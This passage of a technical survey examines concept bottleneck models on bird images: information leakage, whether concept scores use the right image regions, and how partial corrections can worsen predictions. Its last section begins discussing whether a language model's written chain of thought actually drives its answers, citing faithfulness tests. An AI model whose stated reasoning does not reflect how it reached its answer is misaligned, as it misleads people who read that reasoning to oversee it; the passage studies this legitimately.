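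Researchers could at least check how much leakage their method measures when there is none, by shuffling each concept's scores among images that share the same true value for that concept. The shuffled scores would keep the same distribution and relation to their own concept, but would lose any further connection to the label. Any leakage the CTL then measures is estimation error, and the model's value before shuffling means little unless it is clearly higher.

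## Do concept scores rest on visible evidence?

A model can predict a concept correctly without using the part of the image that the concept describes. Suppose a photograph shows a crow from the front, with its wings out of view. The model could recognise the crow by its head and output "black wing: present" because crows have black wings. This output would match the standard bird labels, but a birdwatcher reading it would assume that the model had detected a black wing.

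In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of bird models' accuracy arises in ways like this. They argue that the problem affects corrections as well as transparency. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species, the task head learns to use it as evidence of the species. Someone who corrects the score after looking at the beak then enters a value that describes the beak, but the task head still treats it as evidence of the species.

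### What the bird labels can support

CUB has two sets of concept labels. In the original set, one crowdworker per photograph marked which concepts were present and rated their own certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). Koh and colleagues introduced the usual set, which gives every photograph of a species the majority vote for that species. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets agree on about 82% of pairs of photograph and concept. Keeping only the pairs with the highest certainty rating discards almost half of them but raises agreement to just 84%.

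In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the species label marks as absent. This can happen when only the males of a species have the attribute. In the remaining cases, the species label lists an attribute that the worker did not mark, often because the bird's pose hid it. Workers also made mistakes, such as marking body and tail attributes in a photograph that shows only the head.

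Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model that scored only visible attributes would match the species labels about 82% of the time. Ordinary CBMs reach about 95%, so they must partly be recognising the species and filling in its typical attributes. This is probably right, but 82% isn't an exact limit, because the figure includes the workers' mistakes, some of which the majority vote removes. If a worker overlooked a visible black wing, a model that detected it would match the species label but not the worker's label.

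The audit next measured how well the concepts identify the species. Several classifiers received only the workers' annotations, and the best of them named the correct species 37.5% of the time. Guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time, and reported accuracies for CBMs and CEMs commonly exceed 70%. The species-level labels would have been useless for this test, because each species has a unique list and a classifier could look up the species from it.

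Models can legitimately do better than 37.5%. The workers' mistakes make their annotations less informative than the photographs, and a yes/no entry for "curved beak" doesn't record how curved the beak is. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species, which may have been too few. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the centre of a reference band, where they expect scores that carry only the annotated concepts to fall. The band has no definite edges, so it can only be used to detect large departures.

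Margeloiu and colleagues had made a similar comparison on knee X-rays. With all ten concepts, their models predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.42 to 0.44, while a head given the true concept values had an error of 0.16, so the concepts contain more information than the models extracted. But joint models trained with a single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while predicting from that concept's true value alone gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The single score must have carried information about the grade beyond its concept.

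### Probing for a route around the scores

High accuracy can have a simple cause, which is that the output depends on something other than the displayed scores. To test for this, Saralajew and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted linear classifiers, or probes, to predict the species from different parts of them. They calculated three differences in accuracy:

- **Bypass gap:** the model's own accuracy minus that of a probe on its concept scores. A large gap suggests that the model uses information the scores don't contain.
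- **Encoding gap:** the accuracy of the probe on the scores minus that of a probe on the same scores rounded to yes or no. This is the accuracy that depends on the decimals.
- **Embedding gap:** the accuracy of a probe on the CEM's internal concept vectors minus that of the probe on its scores.

The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| Concept labels in training | Model | Own accuracy | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
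|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per species | CBM | 72.6% | 3.61 | 0.58 | – |
| Per species | CEM | 76.9% | 7.23 | 0.14 | 5.30 |
| Per photograph | CBM | 58.2% | 1.04 | 5.11 | – |
| Per photograph | CEM | 67.5% | 15.31 | 13.45 | 16.34 |

The CEM's predictions depend on more than its scores. With labels for each photograph, a linear probe on the scores identified 52.2% of the species correctly, and one on the vectors identified 68.6%, about as many as the model itself. A linear probe can therefore recover the model's accuracy when its input contains the necessary information.

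The CBM's gap needs a different explanation, because its task head receives only the scores and so cannot bypass them. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that some of the gap arises because the head was trained with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards. A gap of three or four points can therefore occur without any bypass. This weakens the evidence from the CEM's 7.23-point gap but hardly affects the evidence from the 15.31-point gap.

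The small encoding gaps under species labels don't show that the scores are clean. Even the rounded scores identified the species of 68% to 70% of the birds, because a list of 112 yes/no entries can serve as a code for the species. The researchers confirmed this by assigning each photograph to the species whose official list differed from the model's in the fewest entries. For the CEM, this gave the right species 70.5% of the time, and the closest list differed in fewer than four entries on average.

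Concept scores can also detect their concepts poorly and still predict the species. The CBM trained on labels for each photograph had a concept AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, but a probe on its scores predicted the right species 57% of the time.

### Limiting each score to a small patch

Saralajew and colleagues suspected that four common design choices let species information into the scores. The network can use the whole photograph for every concept. All concepts share one internal vector. A longer vector can raise many scores at once, regardless of its direction. In joint training, errors in predicting the species change the concept scores.

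They built a model that restricts all four. It uses BagNet, the network of local features that HIVE also tested. Each feature depends on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the image. The score for concept i is

sᵢ(x) = max₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ cos(zᵢ(u, v), pᵢ),

where zᵢ(u, v) is the vector for that concept at position (u, v) and pᵢ is a learned vector that represents the concept. The cosine compares only their directions, so length has no effect. The model learns from concept labels alone, and a probe on the frozen scores then measures how well they identify the species. The table compares this model, in the second row, with variants trained on the same species labels.

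| Area each feature can use | Concept vectors | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Joint with species | 70.6% | 55.0% |
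| Most or all of the image | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |

Limiting each feature to a patch had the largest effect, reducing species accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to the reference value of 37%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from beyond a local patch. But some of that information is legitimate, because the concepts include the bird's size and overall shape, which a small patch can't show, and concept accuracy fell too. Replacing the network may also have changed more than the area of the image it could use.

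The comparison of training methods is cleaner because the network stayed the same. Adding the species loss raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Joint training therefore made the scores less accurate for the concepts they are named after, even though each score could use only a small patch of the image.

Sharing one vector lowered both kinds of accuracy, so it doesn't appear to add species information here. The researchers explain that one vector can align with two concepts only if those concepts have nearly the same direction. The colour and pattern of a wing appear in the same patch, so a shared vector that matched one well would match the other less well.

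The audit did not vary vector length in this set of models. In a separate CBM, length accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores, and removing its influence reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% while concept accuracy barely changed. The researchers take this as evidence that length carries species information. But this model also used a shared vector, so part of the drop may come from competition between concepts. The audit did not test every combination of the four choices, and the researchers present the results as evidence about mechanisms, not as an exact breakdown of a CBM's accuracy.

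### Heads that stand in for wings and tails

A score that depends on one small patch may still depend on the wrong patch. CUB marks the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether a concept's score peaked near the right part. They counted a hit if the centre of the highest-scoring patch was within 15% of the image width (about 34 pixels) of the part's marked position. They included only visible parts and concepts that the model had correctly marked as present.

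| Part named by the concept | Hits, trained on species labels | Hits, trained on photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A random point in the image would be a hit at most about 7% of the time, so the 1% for tails means that the model was using other parts of the image. With species labels, its evidence for body, wing and tail concepts usually came from the head. A bird's head is especially useful for recognising its species, and in these labels the species determines every concept, so a patch of the head can predict the colour of the tail.

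Labels for each photograph weakened this shortcut but didn't eliminate it. A stricter test compared concepts with the same descriptor but different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. The peak was closer to the correct part in 56.9% of cases with photograph labels and 51.9% with species labels, where chance is 50%.

Earlier studies had found similar problems in ordinary CBMs, but had to estimate which pixels mattered. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird under both joint and independent training. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods the researchers tried. They cautioned that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

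*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turned such checks into a score. For every image that contains a concept, it finds the region the model used to predict that concept and checks whether the region contains the annotated part. The concept trustworthiness score is the share of images that pass, averaged over all concepts. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts of standard CBMs failed with each of eight underlying networks. For these models, the region is again uncertain because it comes from an attribution method such as GradCAM. The audit's restricted model avoids this uncertainty because the patch behind each score is known exactly, but an ordinary CBM or CEM can't be checked this way.

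### What happens when the part is hidden

Hiding part of the image works with any model. If the score for "black tail" depends on the tail, hiding the tail should change it much more than hiding the beak does.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* tested whether concept scores depend on the relevant part of the image by blacking out parts of bird photographs. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, hiding the relevant part changed the concept score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour after the tail was hidden. The paper also proves that a predictor can be accurate on a concept while using only other concepts, if they are correlated strongly enough with it, so high concept accuracy doesn't show that the model used evidence of the concept itself.

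For the CEM, the two changes were 0.035 and 0.034. The paper considers CEMs a promising way to reduce the problem, partly because their scores resisted manipulation better in another test. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the small changes as insensitivity to the evidence. Their interpretation fits the bird results better, because a score that depends on the tail should change a lot when the tail is hidden, and the CEM's scores barely changed in either case.

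The manipulation test used simple images with a square or triangle at each position, where the shape at one position gives no clue to the others. The researchers searched for changes elsewhere in the image that altered a shape's score as much as possible. The CEM's scores changed by up to 0.724 on average, while those of a seven-layer CBM could be reversed completely. But when the researchers hid shapes, the CBM responded as it should, with its score changing by 0.500 when the relevant shape was hidden and 0.052 when others were. The CEM's changes were 0.380 and 0.355. Hiding shapes, the test on which the CBM did better, is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because deliberately constructed changes can produce images unlike any a user would submit.

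When the audit hid the part relevant to a concept by blurring it, the CEM's score for that concept fell by only 0.034, 0.017 more than when a random area was blurred. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the new prediction.

In the restricted model, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than a random blur did. Most of this drop came from head concepts, whose scores fell by an average of 0.755 when the head was blurred. Scores for concepts about other parts fell by only 0.135 when those parts were blurred. This is consistent with the model using the head as evidence for the rest of the body.

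The two models' drops aren't directly comparable because the models used different networks, cropped the photographs differently and were tested on different pairs of photograph and concept. The restricted model's scores also range from −1 to 1, while the CEM's are probabilities. When a probability is near 1, a large fall in the raw score barely changes it. For example, if the raw score falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. Blurring also removes colour imperfectly, since a blurred black wing may still look black. The CEM's scores may therefore depend on the relevant parts more than this test suggests, although a user who sees only the probabilities would not notice this.

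Saralajew and colleagues claim that poorly grounded scores undermine corrections, but they ran no interventions to test this. The success of simulated corrections on the bird data doesn't show whether they are right, because those corrections came from the species lists that the models had learned. A crowdworker looking at the photograph would have entered a different value for nearly one concept in five.

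### Synthetic data with exact labels

The audit covers only CUB, the dataset that researchers use most. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found CUB in 72 of them. They classify its labels as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. A model may fail on such data because of a bad design or because it learned from bad labels, so Skirzyński and colleagues built benchmarks where a program generates both the images and the labels.

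In one benchmark, models classify fictional robots into two types by their body parts. A program draws each robot from a list of parts, so every concept label is correct for its image, and a known rule relates the parts to the type. With the concepts from this rule, a CBM was 84.5% accurate before corrections and 92.0% accurate after someone corrected every concept. An ordinary network was 88% accurate.

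The robots' knees were too small to see in the images, and the CBM predicted them no better than chance. On the bird data, a model can infer a hidden tail from the head. If the CBM could have inferred the knees from the robots' other parts in the same way, it would have done better. Synthetic data can thus remove the correlations that let a model appear to detect something that isn't visible.

Exact labels don't make up for a missing concept. In a second version, the concept list contained only the six foot shapes that appeared in training, and 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes. Even when every listed concept was correct, the CBM classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was still about two percentage points below the ordinary network's.

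Skirzyński and colleagues also used CLIP to label the concepts. Correcting all of the CBM's concept scores to the true values then lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, they rounded the model's own scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so the model had been relying on the exact values of the scores. Developers could run this check on many other models, since it requires no concept labels.

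In the second benchmark, models judge whether a completed Sudoku is valid. The 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. The models could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided. A CBM decided 79.8% of the boards, and an ordinary network 2.6%. When the images were harder to read, the CBM's share fell to 58.8%. Each concept detector had become only slightly less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. If errors are independent, this implies that the error rate per concept rose from about 1% to 2.5%.

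These results show that concept models can work well when the concepts are complete, visible and correctly labelled. Skirzyński and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks simplify real tasks, and they expect their findings to apply only where the same mechanism operates. The experiments measure accuracy and the effect of corrections, but not which pixels the detectors use.

### Are the listed concepts present?

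A user reading an explanation may first want to know whether the concepts it names are in the image. Many recent models use CLIP to score hundreds of concepts, then switch off most of them for each image to keep the explanation short. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) tested whether the remaining concepts are correct.

Their measure combines three quantities. Sparsity, S, is the share of concepts that are switched off. Precision, P, is the share of active concepts that annotators marked as present in that image. A is the accuracy on the task. Clarity is their harmonic mean,

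Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A),

which is low if any of the three is low. The table shows three of their models on CUB, using all 312 attributes and the labels for each photograph. "Concept accuracy" is the usual measure, the share of all yes/no entries that are correct.

| Source of the concept scores | Species accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Concept accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
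| CLIP, more active concepts | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 78.5% | 0.33 |
| CLIP, fewer active concepts | 68.8% | 0.974 | 0.175 | 88.2% | 0.37 |
| Predictor trained on concept labels | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 90.2% | 0.72 |

The model with the best species accuracy used about 51 concepts per photograph, of which about 8 were correct. Panousis and Marcos show two photographs with 28 and 30 attributes marked as present, and at that rate randomly chosen concepts would be right about 10% of the time. The trained predictor used about 11 concepts and got 6 right. CLIP recognised these attributes only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, but the classifier could still use its scores to identify the species. Schmalwasser and colleagues' random concepts worked in much the same way.

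Concept accuracy hides most of this difference because it counts every absent attribute a model leaves out as correct. The sparser CLIP model's accuracy is only two points below the trained predictor's, even though the predictor's precision is three times as high.

Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge from the active concepts whether a model had classified an image correctly. Each person rated 30 images on a five-point scale from "almost sure it's wrong" to "almost sure it's right". The average rating, which the study calls trust, correlated strongly with Clarity (r = 0.975), slightly less with precision (0.940) and not significantly with species accuracy (−0.468). The p-values imply that these correlations are based on only eight data points, too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision alone. The study measured people's confidence in the models, not how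 often their judgments were right.

Precision depends on the crowdworkers' annotations, so if the model lists a concept that a worker overlooked, it counts as the model's error. We also can't tell from precision why a model listed a concept. For example, a model that recognises a crow by its head and then lists the usual features of crows would have high precision on most photographs.

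## Can a correct correction make the prediction worse?

A model can make a good prediction because two of its concept errors cancel out. Suppose a model has two concepts and computes the probability that the label is 1 as

p = sigmoid(3c₁ − 3c₂ + 1).

The true label is 1 and neither concept is present, but the model has scored both as 1. The first error adds 3 to the sum in the brackets and the second subtracts 3, so the probability is the same as with the true values. The table shows the effect of correcting the errors.

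| Concepts corrected | Sum | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| c₁ only | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
| c₂ only | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Both | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |

If someone notices and corrects only the first error, the model's answer changes from right to wrong, even though the new value is true. Correcting the second error as well makes the answer right again. A test that compares the uncorrected model with the fully corrected one shows no harm, because the loss is 0.313 in both cases.

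The harm comes from correcting some errors and leaving others, which people will usually do if a model has dozens of concepts. Leakage isn't the cause here, since the scores are plain yes/no values with nothing hidden in them. When the task head also receives an unnamed residual, a true correction can make the prediction worse in more ways.

### When leakage might be harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts some leakage for the sake of accuracy when a concept set is incomplete. His position paper, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proposes two conditions for benign leakage, which should supply the missing information without interfering with corrections.

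The conditions are easiest to state for a hybrid CBM, whose task head receives the concept scores Ĉ and a separate residual Z. As before, C is the set of true concepts, X is the photograph and Y is the label.

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Someone who already knows the true concepts can learn as much about the label from the residual as from the whole photograph.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The score for a concept should add as much about the label to everything else the head receives as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

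Suppose a species is identified by its stripes and the shape of its beak, but only the stripes are on the concept list. A residual that encodes only the beak shape would meet both conditions if the model predicts the stripes accurately. If the residual also encoded the stripes, the score for "striped chest" would add almost nothing, which would violate localisation.

Training for localisation directly is probably intractable in most models, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a simpler loss, L_int, which is the task loss after every concept score has been set to its true value. He proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. He has no such proof for localisation, but he expects minimising L_int to produce it too, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected score is simpler than learning a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

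He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed activations barely responded to corrections after ordinary training, but responded strongly after training with L_int. Before any correction, it classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. Their average concept AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.937 and 0.939.

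He also compared the inputs with the largest weights in the two task heads. On average, the heads shared 4.31 of their top five inputs for each species, nearly as many as two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting point (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. This suggests that the head uses the named concepts much as a model without a residual would. But it also has hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed activations, which together presumably account for most of the 26-point lead in accuracy.

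Espinosa Zarlenga considers sufficiency and localisation necessary for a model to be both accurate and intervenable when its concept set is incomplete, but he doesn't claim that they make a model intervenable. They describe the information the task head receives, and intervenability also depends on how the head uses it. A hybrid CBM may meet both conditions and still fail to respond to corrections.

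### How a correction can spoil the residual

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, examined what can still go wrong when the two conditions hold. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors. They define intervention harm for any set S of corrected concepts as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average task loss when the concepts in S have their true values, the other concepts keep their predicted scores and the residual stays the same. R_∅ is the average loss without corrections. An intervention is harmful if η(S) is above zero. Endpoint harm is the harm after correcting every concept, and partial harm is the harm after correcting only some. If the example at the start of this section were the entire dataset, η would be 1.814 for correcting c₁, −0.295 for correcting c₂ and 0 for correcting both.

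Verghese and colleagues prove that endpoint harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. Their proof constructs a model with one named concept. Call it stripes, and suppose that half of all birds have them (C = 1). Independently, half of all birds have a hooked beak (U = 1), which is not on the concept list. The task is to predict the number

Y = C + bU,

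where b could be 10. The model gets the stripes wrong with a small probability p.

The residual in this model stores whether the value for the beak differs from the predicted value for the stripes. The task head can recover the beak value by combining the residual with the stripes prediction. The result is correct even when the stripes prediction is wrong, because the residual was computed from the same wrong prediction.

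Suppose a bird has stripes and a hooked beak, but the model predicts no stripes. The predicted stripe value is 0 and the beak's value is 1, so the residual encodes "different". The head infers a hooked beak and predicts 0 + 10 = 10, when the right answer is 11. Someone then corrects the stripe value to 1. The residual still encodes "different", so the head infers that the beak is not hooked and predicts 1 + 0 = 1. The squared error rises from 1 to 100.

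If the model was right about the stripes, the correction changes nothing. The average squared error therefore rises from p to b²p. With p = 0.01 and b = 10, it rises from 0.01 to 1. The sufficiency gap is the entropy of the model's mistakes about the stripes, which here is only about 0.08 bits out of the 1 bit that the residual should supply. Even when p is small enough to bring the gap close to zero, a large enough b can make the increase in error as large as desired.

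Localisation holds because it compares only amounts of information, not what the information is about. The true stripes hold 1 bit about the label. Once the residual is known, the predicted stripes also supply 1 bit about the label, but they do so by revealing the beak. The concepts-task leakage score from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* would not detect the problem either, because the predicted stripes alone hold slightly less information about the label than the true ones.

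The result goes a little further than Espinosa Zarlenga's caveat, because a better task head could not solve this problem. With this residual, p = 0.01 and b = 10, no head could bring the average squared error after the correction below 0.99. The harm can be arbitrarily large in absolute terms, but it stays below 4p as a share of the label's variance, so it disappears as sufficiency becomes exact. Training with L_int would also discourage such a residual, which causes a large loss once the concept is correct. The proof shows that the two conditions don't rule out harm, but only experiments can show how often trained models cause it.

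### Average gain and monotone gain

Whether a model counts as intervenable depends on how the definition treats corrections that make the prediction worse. Laguna and colleagues' average gain can even change sign depending on the choice of edits. In the two-concept example, correcting one concept at random gives an average gain of −0.759. Always correcting c₂ gives 0.295, and correcting both gives 0.

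Verghese and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, monotonicity. For every set S of concepts already corrected and every further concept i,

R_(S∪{i}) ≤ R_S.

If monotonicity holds, correcting one more concept never raises the average loss, whatever the order. The example violates this at two steps. Correcting c₁ first raises the loss from 0.313 to 2.127. Correcting c₂ first lowers it to 0.018, but then correcting c₁ raises it back to 0.313. The second order therefore violates monotonicity even though the loss never exceeds its starting value.

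Monotonicity still averages over cases, so a model can satisfy it even if some true corrections make individual predictions worse. This is reasonable, because a true fact can mislead even an ideal reasoner. For example, the white underparts of an unusual black tern make the right species seem less likely. Over many cases, though, learning more would not make such a reasoner less accurate, because its average loss would equal the uncertainty about the label given what it knows, and more knowledge can't increase that uncertainty.

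A task head falls short of this ideal partly because its input doesn't include which values a person has checked. A 1 that a birdwatcher enters is identical to a confident 1 from the model, so the head gives both the same weight.

Checking monotonicity in full is practical only for short concept lists, because k concepts give k·2ᵏ⁻¹ possible steps, which is 80 for five concepts but about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ for 50.

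### Penalising harmful steps

To encourage monotonicity, Verghese and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ_(S∪{i}) − ℓ_S)].

Here ℓ_S is the loss on a single case after correcting the concepts in S. The training procedure samples steps at random, anywhere from the first correction to the last, and penalises any that raise the loss. In the example with two concepts, the four possible steps are equally likely and the average penalty is 0.527. Because the penalty applies to each case separately, it is stricter than the definition of monotonicity.

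A model could avoid the penalty by predicting badly before the correction. Verghese and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with the ordinary task loss, which keeps prediction loss low before any corrections, and L_int, which keeps it low after all of them. If the loss never rises as corrections are made, it stays between those two values. Verghese and colleagues also prevent the penalty from changing the concept predictions, so only the residual and the task head can adapt to it.

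They first trained 10,500 small hybrid models on synthetic data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones. With only five named concepts, they could test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders in which the five could be corrected. In models trained with neither L_int nor the penalty, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. L_int removed the average endpoint harm but not the partial harm. Adding the penalty to L_int reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The penalty alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int did.

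The bird experiment used 80 lists of 50 attributes, chosen to vary in how much they leave unexplained about the species. For each list, the researchers trained three hybrid models on features from a frozen CLIP network and tested them with the same 512 random orders of correction. L_int lowered average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting everything helped slightly on average. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the penalty reduced this to 51.4% and barely changed accuracy (78.21% without the penalty and 78.11% with it).

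The harm behind the 91.2% figure was small. An order counted as harmful if the average test loss rose more than 10⁻⁸ above its starting value at any of the 49 intermediate states. Even a correction with no real effect would exceed that threshold about half the time by chance. Each model's largest partial harm, the worst of about 25,000 sampled states, averaged 0.0054, so the probability assigned to the true species fell by about 0.5% of its value on a typical photograph.

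The penalty lowered this figure to 0.0004, which is better evidence that the penalty works than the drop in the number of harmful orders. But these averages don't show how many predictions changed from right to wrong, and an average can be small even when the predictions for a few photographs get much worse.

Some of the measured harm may come from changing scores when the model was already right. Replacing a score of 0.8 with 1 in such a case can remove information that the head was using, as it did with the striped chests in the section on leakage. Some of the corrections were probably also wrong, because they came from the crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs.

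Less complete concept lists tended to produce more harm. In the bird experiment, this applied to endpoint harm, the largest partial harm and the share of harmful orders. In the synthetic data, giving the hidden concepts more influence on the label increased endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders, but had no detectable effect on the largest partial harm. All the bird lists left out a lot of information about the species, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm would remain with a nearly complete list.

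### Combinations the model has never seen

Verghese and colleagues suggest that partial corrections make predictions worse by creating unrealistic combinations of concepts. If a model has wrongly predicted brown wings and a brown back for a black bird and someone corrects only the wings, the task head receives black wings and a brown back, a combination it may rarely have seen in training. The corrected concepts may also no longer fit the residual. Unrealistic combinations can arise even when the concept list is complete.

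This explanation is plausible, and the penalty may work because it trains the head on mixtures of true and predicted values. But the experiments didn't measure how unusual the harmful combinations were. When errors cancel out, correcting one of them can also make the prediction worse without creating an unusual combination. In the example with two concepts, birds with only one of the concepts might be common.

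The bird experiment may also have created stranger combinations of attributes than a person would. It corrected attributes one at a time, so a bird could temporarily be marked as having both the brown wings the model predicted and the black wings it really had. Repeating the experiment but correcting related attributes together, as Koh and colleagues did in their bird test, would show how much of the harm comes from these contradictions.

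Another remedy is to update the values that the person didn't correct. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds a model that takes the partly corrected concept list and revises the remaining predictions. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend this idea to the residual. Their model learns how the concept scores and the residual vary together, and represents them with a joint normal distribution. When someone corrects all the concepts, the mean of the residual changes from μ_r to

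μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c).

The difference z_c − μ_c is how far the corrections moved the concept scores. Σ_rc contains the covariances between the residual and the concepts, and Σ_cc contains the covariances among the concepts. If a single concept has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the residual, raising its score by 2 raises the residual by 1.

On the bird data with 22 concepts, this model's accuracy rose from 68.2% to more than 90% when all the concepts were corrected. A linear classifier that received only the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the residual still contributed useful information. Training with L_int was especially important when the residual was large. With 500 residual variables, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy of a model trained without L_int, but with L_int, corrections helped about as much as they did with 20 variables.

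These comparisons vary the training loss and the size of the residual, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from updating the residual. The intervention curves also average over random orders of correction, so they can rise even if some orders make the prediction worse along the way. On photographs of animals, the first few corrections slightly lowered the AUROC of the concept predictions before it recovered, so updating related concepts can apparently introduce new errors.

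This update also would not repair the model in Verghese and colleagues' proof. In the proof, the predicted stripes and the residual are statistically independent, so their covariance is zero and correcting the stripes would leave the residual unchanged.

A residual can also be unreliable because the photograph is unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied corrections under these conditions in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* summarises this and related work as showing that models that let information bypass the concepts may fail to recover their accuracy even when every concept has its true value.

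### Other models and other ways to choose corrections

The experiments by Verghese and colleagues cover only hybrid CBMs in which the concept predictor, residual and task head are all linear. The robot benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues provides some evidence about other designs, including ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and ECBM, which learns concepts and labels jointly. The table shows accuracy after replacing predicted concepts with their true values.

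| Model | Concept list | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Complete | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CEM | Complete | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| ProbCBM | Complete | 86.8% | 87.2% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| ECBM | Complete | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| ProbCBM | Some foot shapes missing | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 86.1% |

Partial corrections did no noticeable harm to the ordinary CBM or the CEM. ECBM lost about two points after one correction, but its standard errors are over a point, so the drop may be due to chance, and it finished well above its starting accuracy. With the incomplete list, ProbCBM lost almost three points after up to three corrections and recovered them once all concepts were correct, so comparing only the first and last columns would miss the drop.

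Skirzyński and colleagues report that ProbCBM's drop is statistically significant and attribute it to how corrections work. A correction replaces a concept's image-dependent vector with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent". If the model can't recognise the concept, as with the robots' tiny knees, it learns almost the same vector for both, so the correction removes information about the image and adds hardly any about the concept.

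Harm isn't limited to random orders, because the corrections in the robot benchmark followed a rule that picks the concepts most likely to change the prediction. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that their random orders may not match how people use a model. A person who corrects three concepts passes through three states instead of 50, so their chance of reaching a harmful one may be much lower than 91.2%. But people tend to correct the errors they can see, and if a visible error cancels a hidden one, correcting it leaves the hidden error to distort the prediction.

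## Does a language model's answer depend on its written reasoning?

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers resembles a concept bottleneck model. The written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, comes between the question and the answer. A person can read it, change it and let the model continue from the changed version. It isn't limited to a fixed set of concepts, so it can mention things that a list of 112 bird attributes would leave out.

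A language model's answer need not depend on its written reasoning. The task head of a CBM receives only the concept scores, whereas a language model receives both the question x and its reasoning t. Its answer has the form f(x, t), but the model may compute it from x alone, in which case the question acts like a residual channel. Whether t affects the answer can differ between models and even between questions, so researchers have to measure it.

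### Four ways to edit the reasoning

The standard tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023). The researchers listed ways a chain of thought could misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and designed edits to detect each one. Most of the experiments used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences, and then asked the model for its final answer.

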